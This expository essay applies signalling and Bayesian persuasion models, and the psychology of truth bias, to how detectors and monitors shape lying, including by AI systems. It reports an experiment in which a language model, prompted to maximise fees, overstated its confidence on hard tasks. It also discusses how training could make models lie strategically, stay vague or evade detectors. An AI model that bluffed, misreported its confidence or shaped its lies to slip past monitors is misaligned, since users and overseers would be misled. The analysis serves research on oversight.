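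Senders may lie much more often under one detector than under another that serves the receiver equally well. Pawlick and colleagues prove that, when the receiver's two mistakes are equally harmful, messages are true at least half the time under aggressive detectors and false at least half the time under conservative ones, in every regime that has a single equilibrium. An earlier poster, *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017), reported that evidence forces mostly truthful behaviour, but it presented results only for aggressive detectors.

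Changing the threshold alone can make this difference. The detector in the earlier table of 100 answers is conservative with its threshold at 8 and aggressive with its threshold at 5. Against a fully opposed sender in the middle regime, 83 percent of statements would be lies with the threshold at 8 and 17 percent with it at 5, but the receiver would be right 83 percent of the time in both cases.

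If an AI assistant lied in most of its statements because its monitor had few false alarms, operators would stop using it. In the game, "busy" and "idle" are only labels, and a sender who usually reverses them resembles someone speaking a private language. The game also shows that an adaptive sender exploits whichever error is more common, and this finding is more transferable.

### Why equal error rates serve the receiver best

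That finding also explains the paper's advice on thresholds. Suppose the attacker follows the detector, trusting an appearance unless there is an alarm. With rates of 90 and 30 percent, a lie fools the attacker 10 percent of the time and a truth 30 percent, so the defender will tell the truth. With rates of 70 and 10 percent, a lie fools the attacker 30 percent of the time and a truth 10 percent, so the defender will lie. With rates of 80 and 20 percent, each fools the attacker 20 percent of the time, so the defender gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The attacker can then follow the detector every time and be right in 80 percent of cases instead of 75.

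All three detectors have the same gap of 60 points between β and α, which Pawlick and colleagues use as their measure of quality. They propose that, for a given quality, the receiver does best when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. They base this on numerical experiments and leave a formal proof for later, but for the middle regime it follows from the strategies they derive. These make the receiver right with probability

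½ × (1 + (β − α) / (1 + |α + β − 1|))

The term between the bars is the difference between the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. For a fixed β − α, the whole expression is largest when the two rates are equal.

Moving a threshold usually changes β − α as well. The result still holds as long as each step down in the threshold adds fewer hits per extra false alarm than the step before, as it does for most detectors. For an aggressive detector, the receiver's accuracy then depends only on β/α, which improves as the threshold rises towards the point of equal errors. For a conservative detector, it depends on (1 − α)/(1 − β), which improves as the threshold falls towards that point.

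The advice differs from the result of plain arithmetic, because the best threshold against an opponent in the middle regime depends on neither the base rate nor the harm from each error. The overseer of a mostly honest system should still be slow to adopt equal error rates, because a false-alarm rate of 20 percent would make any real lies hard to find among the false alarms.

The equilibrium strategy is also useful to a receiver who knows little about the sender. With the aggressive detector, an attacker who trusts every appearance that raises no alarm, and disbelieves five in six of those that do, is right 75 percent of the time whatever the defender does. Pawlick and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds in general. But a receiver who faced a mostly honest sender would do better to believe everything.

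### When a better detector helps the sender

A deceiver can do better against an accurate detector than against a bad one. In Pawlick and colleagues' honeypot example, the defender is the deceiver. When 10 percent of the systems were decoys, the defender did best against the most accurate of the three detectors compared. When 40 percent were decoys, it did better against a bad detector.

Giving the attacker a better detector can help the defender, because an attacker without good evidence attacks everything. Suppose a company has 90 real systems and 10 decoys. An attacker with a poor detector attacks all 100. If the detector instead has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, then in equilibrium the attacker judges 95 percent of each kind correctly, and on average attacks 85.5 real systems and half a decoy. The defender has saved 4.5 real systems and lost 9.5 chances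 to trap the attacker. The defender is better off if an attack on a real system is more than about twice as bad as a lost chance.

For the same reason, a deceiver may deliberately leave some clues. A defender who hid every decoy perfectly would face the reckless attacker again, and Pawlick and colleagues conclude that decoy designers should not always try to remove every trace. The defender benefits from detectable decoys only when it cares much more about one type than the other. If both of the attacker's possible mistakes were worth the same to the defender, better detection could only hurt the defender.

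### When only lies set off the detector

The defender and attacker have completely opposed interests, but *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies players whose interests partly overlap. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a piece of work, and reports a number. The receiver then chooses a number and wants it to match the truth. The sender wants the receiver's choice to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount b, the sender's bias. In the main example, each player's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one that player wanted. The detector flags a false report with probability β and never flags a true one.

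Suppose that every sender reports the truth and the receiver believes every unflagged report. A truthful sender loses b², so this is an equilibrium only if a sender who lied would lose at least as much. Nobody lies, so there are no flags, and Bayes' rule does not restrict what the receiver may believe after a flag. The receiver can therefore plan to respond to a flag with the action that hurts the sender most, which is 0 after a report of 0.5 or more and 1 after a lower report.

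A lie is now a gamble between the number the sender reported and another at least 0.5 away. For some senders the average result of the gamble is exactly the number they want, but they still lose from its variance, which is at least β(1 − β)/4. So honesty is an equilibrium whenever

β(1 − β)/4 ≥ b²

With a bias of 0.1, a sender loses 0.01 by being honest. Even if the detector catches only 5 percent of lies, the sender stays honest, because it would lose about 0.012 by telling the most tempting lie.

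A slightly better choice of responses extends the range at the top, so that for this bias full honesty is possible at any hit rate from about 4 to 98 percent. Above 98 percent but short of 100, it fails because lying is almost no longer a gamble. A sender who lies can count on the flag and choose the lie for the response that the flag will bring. The receiver's best attainable result can therefore get worse as the detector improves. The earlier argument that a free detector never harms a receiver who knows its rates does not apply here, because it assumed that senders do not react. Balbuzanov also shows that if senders may make vague statements, such as "between 0.6 and 0.9", full honesty is possible at every hit rate above the lower limit.

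All this holds only if the two sides want nearly the same thing. At a bias of 0.2, the range of hit rates that support full honesty narrows to between 20 and 87 percent, and at 0.25 only a hit rate of exactly 50 percent supports it. Above 0.25, no hit rate below 100 percent does, because for some senders any response to a flag is at least as good as the result of being honest. Even with a small bias, honesty is only one of several equilibria. In another, senders with high numbers tell the truth and the rest all send the same message.

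The honest equilibrium depends just as much on the zero false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector flagged even one true report in 1,000. If all senders were honest, every flag would be a false alarm, and a receiver who followed Bayes' rule would have to ignore it. Senders could then lie safely, so honesty would no longer be an equilibrium. An automated pipeline that penalises every flagged report by a fixed rule avoids this problem because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the flag is likely to be right.

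### AI agents that report their own confidence

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The Confidence Game* (2026). In each of two rounds, a user can do a task themselves or pay an AI agent a fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports what it knows, while a strategic agent wants the fee, which it earns whether or not it succeeds. The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is.

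Failure on a delegated task takes the place of a separate detector. In the paper's experiments, agents succeed on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones. Failure therefore follows 85 percent of false claims of high confidence and 15 percent of true ones. It works like a flag with those two rates, but it arrives after the user has paid, so it can only affect whether the user hires the agent again. A user who believed that all agents were honest would attribute every failure to bad luck, and a strategic agent could bluff without hurting its chance of being rehired. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

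How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation. Suppose the user delegates only when the agent reports high confidence. If the agent's reputation would survive a failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task. If it would lose the next job after one failure, and cares enough about that job, it bluffs on only some hard tasks. It bluffs on a larger share of them when the user trusts it more, since a trusting user forgives more. Strategic agents may also report low confidence on easy tasks, but only when the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.

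The researchers then put a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. They told it that it was a strategic agent and gave it its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the first round, it claimed high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and 56 percent of hard ones.

A user can apply Bayes' rule to those figures. If half of the tasks are easy, the chance that a task is easy after a high report is 100 percent when all agents are honest, 78 percent when half of them are strategic and 64 percent when all are. When all are strategic, the agent's chance of success is just under 60 percent, the level at which delegating becomes worthwhile in this game, so the user should do the task. Knowing the rates keeps the user from delegating when it isn't worthwhile, but it does not restore the lost information. Arghal and colleagues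 estimate that the model's reporting makes a user who takes reports at face value lose 68 percent of the possible gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the model reports would still suffer 71 percent of that loss.

### How well an AI model fits the role of sender

A sender in these games has a stable preference about what the receiver does, and acts on it. In the experiment, this preference came from the prompt, which instructed the model to maximise its fees. When the model's own estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that a model can act consistently on a preference it is given, but it doesn't establish that models have such preferences without being given them.

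The model also predicted the user's behaviour poorly. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance of delegation at 68 percent on average, and it underestimated how safe its reputation was. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72 percent of them. The amount of bluffing varied with the wording of the prompt but stayed high throughout. An equilibrium may therefore predict the direction in which a model will skew its reports better than it predicts the size of the skew.

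On real tasks, a model may not know its own type. When the researchers gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions without any game, its average confidence was 82 percent and its accuracy was 73 percent. The game's incentives doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy, from about 10 points to 19, and halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, from 0.285 to 0.139. Some of the false confidence was honest error, which no incentive would remove, and some was a response to the payoff.

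Senders can adapt without planning. If developers train a model on rewards that depend on whether users rely on it, or on penalties for flagged answers, training can move its rate of lying towards the rate that scores best, much as natural selection produced opossums that play dead. Arghal and colleagues similarly say that tuning on human feedback can produce the motive without anyone designing it. On this reading, the base rate might stay fixed while a given version of a model is in use and change between versions. An overseer could then rely on plain arithmetic between rounds of training, but would have to measure the base rate again after each one.

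The payoffs in these games match those of real AI systems less closely. A fully opposed sender wants the receiver to be wrong about everything, even to reject good work, and few AI systems have a reason to want that. An agent that gains from being used wants its work accepted whether it is good or bad, as in *The Confidence Game*. An assistant that mostly shares the user's aims, but wants to look a little better than it is, is closer to Balbuzanov's biased sender, although the detectors described earlier all raise some false alarms, unlike the one in that model.

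All three models also assume that the sender cannot alter the error rates. A human liar cannot retune a polygraph, but training that rewards a model for avoiding flags may change both how often it lies and how its lies look to the detector. If this makes its lies harder to detect, β falls, and a receiver who still uses the old likelihood ratio will make a mistake that none of these equilibria allows for.

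## Why an imperfect detector can lead a sender to lie more

The senders in the previous section decide what to say once they know the truth. A sender may instead commit to a policy before learning the truth. The standard model of this is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The sender chooses how often to misreport each state of the world and cannot change the policy after learning the state. The receiver knows the policy and applies Bayes' rule to the message.

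In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) add a detector that catches some lies and never flags a true statement. They show that a better detector can make the sender lie more and leave the receiver no better off.

### Lying just enough

Suppose a dealer has 1,000 used cars, of which 300 are sound and 700 are faulty. The dealer knows which are which and wants to sell them all. Buyers want a car only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be sound, so without more information they won't buy any, because each car has only a 30 percent chance of being sound.

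A dealer who always told the truth would sell 300 cars. One who called every car sound would sell none, because the claim would carry no information. The best policy is to call all 300 sound cars sound and lie about 300 of the faulty ones, or about 43 percent of them. A car the dealer calls sound is then exactly 50 percent likely to be sound, which is just enough to persuade a buyer, so the dealer sells 600.

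Suppose a detector now catches 30 percent of lies. If the dealer kept the same policy, it would flag 90 of the 300 lies. The unflagged cars that the dealer calls sound would include 300 sound ones and 210 faulty ones, so each would be 59 percent likely to be sound. That is more than buyers need, so the dealer can lie about more of the faulty cars, up to 429, or 61 percent of them. The detector flags 129 of these lies, which leaves 300 sound cars and 300 faulty ones. The dealer sells 600 cars, as before.

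The detector doesn't help buyers. Without it, the dealer admits that 400 cars are faulty, and half of the other 600 are faulty too. With it, the dealer admits that 271 are faulty and the detector exposes another 129, which again leaves 600 cars, half of them faulty. In both cases buyers make the right decision about 700 cars, the same number as if they never bought.

In general, let μ be the share of cases in which the state is good, t the belief at which the receiver acts, β the hit rate and x the share of bad cases in which the sender lies. The sender sets x so that an unflagged claim of a good state is true with probability t:

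μ / (μ + (1 − μ)x(1 − β)) = t

which gives

x = μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ)(1 − β))

As β rises, so does x, until the sender lies in every bad case. That happens when

β = 1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ))

For the dealer, this cut-off is 57 percent of lies caught. Below it, extra lies cancel any improvement in the detector. Min and Ederer point out that a receiver should therefore pay for a better detector only if it exceeds the cut-off. The cut-off is higher when the receiver is harder to persuade. If only 10 percent of the cars were sound, for example, a detector would have to catch more than 89 percent of lies to be of any use to buyers.

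### Above the cut-off

Once the dealer is lying about every faulty car, better detection hurts the dealer and helps buyers. The dealer can reduce this loss by also lying about some of the sound cars.

A dealer can still sell a sound car after calling it faulty, because if the detector flags the claim, buyers learn that the car is sound and buy it. If the detector is good enough and the dealer rarely admits that a faulty car is faulty, even an unflagged claim that a car is faulty can leave buyers with even odds that it is sound. When the detector catches 80 percent of false claims, the dealer calls 167 of the 300 sound cars faulty and 667 of the 700 faulty cars sound. Buyers refuse only the 533 faulty cars that the dealer calls sound and the detector flags.

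| Lies caught | Faulty cars called sound | Sound cars called faulty | Cars sold | Cars buyers are right about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 600 | 700 |
| 30% | 429 | 0 | 600 | 700 |
| 57% | 700 | 0 | 600 | 700 |
| 80% | 667 | 167 | 467 | 833 |

At a hit rate of 80 percent, five in six of the dealer's statements are lies, yet buyers do better than at any lower hit rate in the table. The number of lies is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector works. As the hit rate approaches 100 percent, the dealer lies about nearly every car, but buyers still learn the truth about nearly all of them.

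### How much depends on commitment

Real senders can rarely commit fully. Min and Ederer also study a sender whose commitment holds only with some known probability. When the commitment fails, the sender says whatever suits it, and the receiver cannot tell whether the commitment held.

If the commitment is strong enough for the hit rate, the results below the cut-off do not change. With a detector that catches 30 percent of lies, the dealer can still sell 600 cars as long as the commitment holds at least 39 percent of the time. Above the cut-off, the dealer can limit the loss from better detection by lying about some of the sound cars, but this takes far more commitment, which in this example must hold at least 95 percent of the time. A less committed dealer facing a good detector calls every car sound, and buyers benefit from each improvement in detection.

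With weak commitment, a better detector can make the receiver worse off. Suppose the dealer's commitment holds 30 percent of the time. If the detector catches 35 percent of lies, too many unflagged claims are false for buyers to believe them. The dealer can then sell a car only by calling a sound one faulty and hoping that the detector exposes the lie. It sells 105 cars this way, all sound, and buyers are right about 805 of the 1,000. If the detector catches 40 percent of lies, buyers find unflagged claims just credible enough to believe, so the dealer goes back to selling 600 cars, half of them faulty, and buyers are right about only 700.

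A language model is committed in one sense, because its general tendency to lie is fixed while its weights are, and receivers can measure that tendency. Training that rewards the model when receivers accept its claims could push the tendency towards the most persuasive rate of lying, but only if receivers react to how often the model currently lies. If they believed every unflagged claim regardless, training would push the model to lie in every bad case. A model that behaves differently in tests than in use is only partly committed, because it does not always follow the measured policy.

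The model also assumes that the receiver refuses by default. This assumption fits an AI agent that needs an overseer's approval for a risky action better than it fits an assistant whose answers users accept by default. Min and Ederer note that if receivers would accept without hearing anything, a sender who could stay silent would do so.

### Adding false alarms

The detectors described earlier in connection with AI all flag some true statements. The figures in this example are not Min and Ederer's, but come from adding a false-alarm rate α to the dealer's problem. An unflagged claim that a car is sound is then true with probability

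μ(1 − α) / (μ(1 − α) + (1 − μ)x(1 − β))

Suppose the detector catches 30 percent of lies and also flags 10 percent of true claims. If the dealer still lied about 429 faulty cars, the unflagged claims would cover 270 sound cars and 300 faulty ones. The chance that such a car was sound would fall from 50 to 47 percent, so buyers would stop buying.

The dealer therefore has to lie less. It calls 386 faulty cars sound, or 55 percent of them. Of the cars it calls sound, 270 sound ones and 270 faulty ones go unflagged, so it sells 540 cars instead of 600. Buyers still judge 700 cars correctly, because they buy 30 fewer sound cars and 30 fewer faulty ones. A flag no longer proves that the dealer lied, because about one in five of the flagged cars that the dealer called sound really is sound.

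With the detector, the dealer lies (1 − α)/(1 − β) times as often as without it. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by the inverse of this factor, so the extra lying exactly cancels the reassurance that an unflagged claim would otherwise give.

Min and Ederer prove the general version of this result. Below the cut-off, a low enough false-alarm rate reduces the sender's payoff and leaves the receiver's unchanged. In the dealer's case, the rate must be below about 11 percent. Above that, the dealer does better by switching to a policy of calling every sound car faulty.

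### Vague statements and richer states

So far, the dealer has had to call each car either sound or faulty. If the dealer may also say "this car is either sound or faulty", the detector becomes useless, whatever its hit rate. The dealer says this about the 300 sound cars and 300 of the faulty ones, and admits that the other 400 are faulty. Every statement is true, and the dealer still sells 600 cars. Vague statements made full honesty easier to sustain in Balbuzanov's model, but its sender wanted nearly the same thing as the receiver.

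Min and Ederer find that detection also becomes useless when there are three or more possible states. With two states, a flag reveals the truth, because a car that is not sound must be faulty, but with three grades, a flag only rules out one. If buyers are demanding enough, the dealer can call the best cars and some middling ones "bad" and the rest "good". Every statement is then a lie, so the detector flags both groups at the same rate and its flags carry no information.

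This second trick works only if buyers have learnt to take the dealer's statements to mean the opposite, so it has limited relevance to ordinary language. Vagueness doesn't depend on such a convention and is easy for a language model. It may not even require commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies a sender who can make only true statements and chooses them after learning the state. The sender's best result with commitment is still an equilibrium outcome as long as, in every state, it leaves the sender at least as well off as if the receiver knew the truth.

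### A laboratory test

In the one direct test, people did not seem to lie more when a detector was added. Samad and Rentschler's conference poster, *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, reports an experiment in which 240 students played a version of the game for money. The computer drew a ball that was red with probability one-third and blue otherwise. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. Before each message, the sender chose the probability of telling the truth about each colour. The receiver saw those probabilities, the message and any flag from the detector.

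The detector caught none of the lies in one group, and 25, 50 or 75 percent in the other three. Each group had 60 students, who kept the same role for 20 paid rounds and changed partners between rounds.

With these odds, the theory's cut-off is a hit rate of 50 percent. In theory, when the ball is blue, senders should lie 50 percent of the time with no detector, 67 percent when the detector catches a quarter of lies, and always when it catches half. When it catches 75 percent, they should lie 93 percent of the time when the ball is blue and 53 percent when it is red. Samad and Rentschler found that lying did not meaningfully rise or fall as detection improved. Because senders did not compensate, the detector helped receivers.

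Receivers followed the theory more closely. They guessed a colour more often the more likely it was, given the sender's policy, the message and any flag. But their guesses shifted gradually, whereas in the model every receiver switches from blue to red when the probability of red reaches 50 percent, which is why a sender gains so much from lying up to that point. If some receivers switch earlier and others later, the sender's best rate of lying may be different, and so may its response to a detector.

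Samad and Rentschler suggest that senders held back because they dislike lying. They also allow that senders may not have been sophisticated enough to see the advantage, or did not expect receivers to use Bayes' rule. The result fits all of these explanations, which lead to different predictions. Practice or good advice should teach senders to see the advantage, but it might do little to change a dislike of lying.

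*Reducing Misinformation* (2023), a working paper by the same economists, since published in a journal, reports a less reassuring response in another experiment. Participants played media firms that could spend money to make their news more accurate. Fact-checking improved the news readers saw, but it did not lead firms to invest more in accuracy, and it reduced their investment when they competed. A firm that saves money on accuracy may publish falsehoods without lying, so a dislike of lying might not restrain it.

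### Would an AI sender hold back too?

Min and Ederer's sender cares about lying and being caught only because they affect what the receiver does. Min and Ederer acknowledge that an aversion to lying would work against their result. Whether an AI model has anything equivalent depends on its training. Developers can penalise false statements regardless of what they would achieve, and a model trained this way may pass up lies that would benefit it, whether or not it feels any aversion to lying.

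An aversion to lying may not keep a model from lying more. The language model in *The Confidence Game*, told to maximise its fees, claimed high confidence on more than half of its hard tasks, so any aversion it had was too weak to prevent this. The human senders also had only 20 rounds to discover that lying more would benefit them, whereas a model gets far more chances during training. How training with lie detectors changes real models is a separate empirical question.

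An aversion to lying would not stop a sender from being vague, either. The students could only say "red" or "blue", so they had to lie to mislead. A chatbot that avoids false statements can still mislead by leaving out a fault or hedging until the reader cannot tell good work from bad.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with language models as senders, using the same four hit rates and testing each with and without a vague option. If lying rose with the hit rate only after training, that would suggest inexperience, more than aversion to lying, had kept the models from lying more at higher hit rates.

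### When the party that runs the detector is a sender too

A platform or AI company that runs a detector also decides which results users see. It may pass on every flag, suppress some or add its own, so choosing a policy is itself a persuasion problem.

*Transparent Tagging for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation* (Yang, Li and Zhu, 2024) models a social network with a platform, a content provider and users. The platform first announces how it will tag posts based on an imperfect detector. The provider then decides how much effort to put into accuracy, and no one else sees that effort. In the simplest version, effort is the probability that a post is authentic. Users see the tag, estimate how likely the post is to be authentic, and comment more favourably when that estimate is higher. The provider wants favourable comments but prefers to put in less effort. All three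 know the detector's error rates.

The platform does best by disclosing everything the detector finds, even though the detector makes errors. The provider's reward for accuracy is the difference in expected comments between an authentic post and a false one. Making the tags any less informative shrinks that difference, and Yang and colleagues prove that the provider makes its maximum effort only under full disclosure.

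Detector errors can greatly reduce the share of posts that are authentic. In one example, a provider makes 66 percent of its posts authentic when the detector misses 5 percent of false posts and flags 5 percent of authentic ones. That share falls to 34 percent when the detector misses 15 percent of false posts and flags 20 percent of authentic ones, because careful work is less likely to be tagged as authentic. By Bayes' rule, a post tagged as false is about 90 percent likely to be false with either detector, but a post tagged as authentic is 97 percent likely to be authentic with the better detector and only 73 percent with the worse one.

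Better detection therefore reduces falsehood in this model, whereas it increased lying in Min and Ederer's. A more accurate detector gives the content provider more reason to produce better posts, but the dealer cannot improve the cars and can only choose what to say about them. For AI, the effect of better detection may depend largely on whether a model or its developer responds to monitoring by doing better work or by describing the same work differently.

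The case for openness also depends on the platform's aims. Yang and colleagues assume that the platform benefits from favourable comments only when the post is authentic. A company that profits whenever users accept its model's output is more like the car dealer. It would prefer to suppress as many flags as it could while keeping unflagged outputs just credible enough for users to accept.

Receivers may also be able to check for themselves. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025), a sender addresses a large audience whose members face different costs of checking. The sender commits to a policy for what it will reveal, but any claim it backs with hard evidence must be true. Each receiver hears the message, estimates the probability μ that the state is good, and checks if doing so costs less than μ(1 − μ), the expected loss from remaining unsure. A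 receiver who thinks good and bad are equally likely will check if the cost is below 0.25, while one who is 90 percent sure will check only if it is below 0.09. A sender can therefore discourage checking by making its audience more certain.

Lukyanov and Safaryan claim that when checking gets cheaper, the sender gives less precise information, because bold claims invite scrutiny. Their own formulas do not support so general a claim. If λ is the share of receivers who check and b is the sender's bias, the sender's expected loss is

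b² + (1 − λ)²μ(1 − μ)

This is smallest when receivers are certain of the truth, so a sender who could commit fully would reveal everything, however easy or hard checking was. When the sender can only show hard evidence or stay silent, the paper calls the effect of easier checking on information ambiguous. The model clearly describes who checks and when, but it does not establish that giving users better checking tools will make senders vaguer.

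## The view that receivers misread detectors: models of bias

The car buyers in the previous examples calculate exactly how likely a car is to be sound. On the third view of detectors, real receivers don't make this calculation, even if they know the error rates. Some may never consider that an output could be false until a flag appears. To test this view, researchers have to separate a receiver's bias from their ability to tell true outputs from false ones, because a receiver who rejects many false outputs may be perceptive or just suspicious of everything.

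### Ability and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying yes-or-no judgements, makes this separation. It assumes every output produces some level of suspicion in the receiver. False outputs produce more suspicion on average, but the levels overlap. In the simplest version, the levels follow two bell curves of equal width, one for false outputs and one for true ones, and the receiver rejects any output whose suspicion level is above a cut-off.

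Let H be the share of false outputs that the receiver rejects, and F the share of true outputs that the receiver rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves and measures a receiver's ability to tell true outputs from false ones. A receiver with a d′ of zero is guessing. The second, the criterion c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c indicates a truth bias, and a negative c indicates a tendency to call outputs false.

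| Receiver | False outputs rejected | True outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |

These two invented receivers are equally good at telling false outputs from true ones. If half of the outputs are false, both are right 67 percent of the time. If only one in ten is false, the trusting receiver is right 81 percent of the time and the suspicious one 53 percent.

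A bias is therefore a mistake only relative to the base rate and the harm from each error. With p for the base rate, A for the cost of accepting a falsehood and R for the cost of rejecting a truth, as before, the expected loss is smallest when

c = ln(R(1 − p) / (Ap)) / d′

If the two errors are equally bad and one output in ten is false, a receiver with a d′ of 1 should set c at 2.2 and accept almost everything. By that standard, even the trusting receiver in the table rejects far too many outputs.

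The formula also defines over-trust and under-use exactly. A flag should lower the receiver's criterion by ln(β/α)/d′. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them false, the detector has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. For a receiver with a d′ of 1, the best criterion falls from 2.2 to 0.1 after a flag and rises to 3.7 when there is no flag. A receiver over-trusts the detector if their criterion moves further than the best criterion does, and under-uses it if their criterion moves less.

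If the receiver's own errors are independent of the detector's, the best use of this detector leaves about 72 mistakes in the 1,000 outputs. Ignoring the flags leaves about 99, and rejecting everything flagged leaves 110. The earlier advice to accept even flagged outputs when both kinds of mistake are equally bad was for a receiver with no evidence except the detector. A receiver who can judge outputs, even imperfectly, does better by using the flags to decide which ones to check more closely.

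People are poor at telling other people's true statements from lies. The typical human judge described earlier, who is right about 65 percent of truths and 43 percent of lies, has a d′ of about 0.2 and a criterion of about 0.3. A judge with so low a d′ who expects one lie in ten statements and considers both errors equally bad would do best to believe everyone.

### Honesty as the default

Truth-default theory may explain why people come close to doing so without calculating anything. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) proposed that people tend to trust others and that this habit serves them well. Most communication is honest, so a person who believes by default is usually right and saves the effort of checking. Believing by default also leads to the lower accuracy on lies noted earlier, which researchers call the veracity effect. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes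 that people recognise fewer than half of the lies they hear in experiments.

People may recognise far fewer lies in everyday life than in lie-detection experiments. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people don't consider whether someone is honest unless something prompts them to. He points out that researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant, and that real participants almost never suspect it. Their accuracy at detecting this lie is near zero, compared with the 54 percent that people reach when a researcher asks them to look for lies. Signal detection theory describes people who are judging a statement, so it does not cover receivers who never ask themselves whether the statement is true.

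What makes a receiver start to judge is a trigger. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deceptive communication in autism, describes the sequence:

1. A strong enough trigger makes the receiver suspicious.
2. The receiver suspends the default and examines the message.
3. If the evidence of deception reaches the receiver's threshold, the receiver judges the message deceptive.
4. If it does not, the truth bias returns and the receiver judges the message honest.

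Third-party warnings are among the triggers that Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, list, and a detector's flag is such a warning. (Their own participants tended to shift an AI detector's verdicts of deception back towards truth.)

A trigger differs from evidence in two ways. Under Bayes' rule, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 has far more weight than one with a ratio of 2, but truth-default theory does not tie a trigger's strength to a likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the flag also still counts after the receiver examines the message, but in the sequence above, a receiver who finds nothing wrong may go back to believing the message as if it had never been flagged.

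With the detector from the last example, treating flags as triggers works well. A receiver who believes every unflagged output and judges the flagged ones like the suspicious receiver in the table makes 78 mistakes, close to the minimum of 72. But in the earlier case of a million outputs, only 100 of them deceptive, the same receiver would reject about 5,000 honest outputs along with 76 of the 90 deceptive ones that the detector flagged. A fixed reaction to flags that looks sensible where falsehood is common can do a lot of damage where it is rare.

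Suspicion mainly moves the criterion. Levine reports that it raises accuracy on lies and lowers accuracy on truths, and that the two effects average out. They do so only when truths and lies are about equally common. In an experiment that Levine and Steven McCornack published in 1990, warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias but did not remove it. Personality seems to work the same way. Research reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* linked a generally trusting nature to more truth bias but not to better or worse lie detection.

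Levine makes an exception for receivers who can check the content of a message. He argues that careful thought does improve accuracy when people know the context, can compare a claim with facts or can ask about motives. On this account, a bare flag on an AI's answer would only make the reader more suspicious, while a flag that pointed to a contradictory tool result could also help the reader judge the answer more accurately.

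A trigger for suspicion may fail if the message is convincing enough. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, most people who read three statements about sexual harassment without further information judged all three truthful. Learning of a possible motive to lie made readers less likely to believe a statement, unless it was of high quality. If flags work like information about a motive, they may have the least effect on fluent, detailed falsehoods, which language models write easily. But the researchers turned to truth-default theory after some results contradicted their hypotheses, so the study supports the theory less strongly than a successful prediction would.

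Some psychologists think suspicion does more harm than Levine allows. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, a 2020 paper by Mariëlle Stel and colleagues, reported two studies in which distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 and 2.09 standard deviations. Participants in a trusting frame of mind rated liars as more deceitful, by 1.07 standard deviations. If these results are right, distrust made participants worse than chance at telling liars from truth-tellers, and a warning could leave receivers less accurate than if they had guessed.

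Levine doubts this. People usually rate liars as about 0.4 standard deviations more deceitful than truth-tellers, and the cues they wrongly rely on, such as averted eyes, are almost useless as signs of either lying or honesty. Relying on a useless cue should push accuracy towards chance but not far below it. He suspects that the small set of speakers included too many smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers. His objection seems sound, and only a study with many more speakers could settle this.

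Stel and her colleague Eric van Dijk restated their finding in *Response* (2021), which also mentions another account of truth bias, the Adaptive Lie Detector theory. It holds that people without good cues make an educated guess, and guess "true" because most communication is honest. The two accounts differ on what a receiver would do after learning that an AI model lies in half of its answers. A receiver making educated guesses should become less trusting at once, even without flags. A receiver who believes by default has no reason to judge a particular answer until something triggers suspicion, though the news about the model might do so.

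### A record that leaves out undetected lies

Receivers who do think about honesty often judge a sender by its record, which may be wrong. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of refurbished phones who faces a long series of buyers. The seller calls every sound phone sound and falsely calls a share u of the faulty ones sound. A platform posts a score between 0 and 1, which buyers read as the chance that the seller admits a fault.

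When the seller admits a fault, the score moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. When someone detects a lie, which happens with probability γ, the score moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. The score doesn't change if the phone is sound or a lie goes undetected.

Suppose the seller has 100 faulty phones, lies about 20 of them and gets caught six times, so u is 0.2 and γ is 0.3. The record then contains 80 honest admissions and six detected lies. The score settles around 80/86, or 93 percent, although the seller is honest about only 80 percent of the faulty phones. In general, admissions enter the record at rate 1 − u and detected lies at rate γu, so the resting score is

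(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

Lemma 1 in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's paper gives the same result. At its resting level r, the score must on average stay where it is after the next faulty phone. The phone pulls the score towards 1 with probability 1 − u, leaves it at r with probability u(1 − γ), and pulls it towards 0 otherwise. Therefore

(1 − u) + u(1 − γ)r = r

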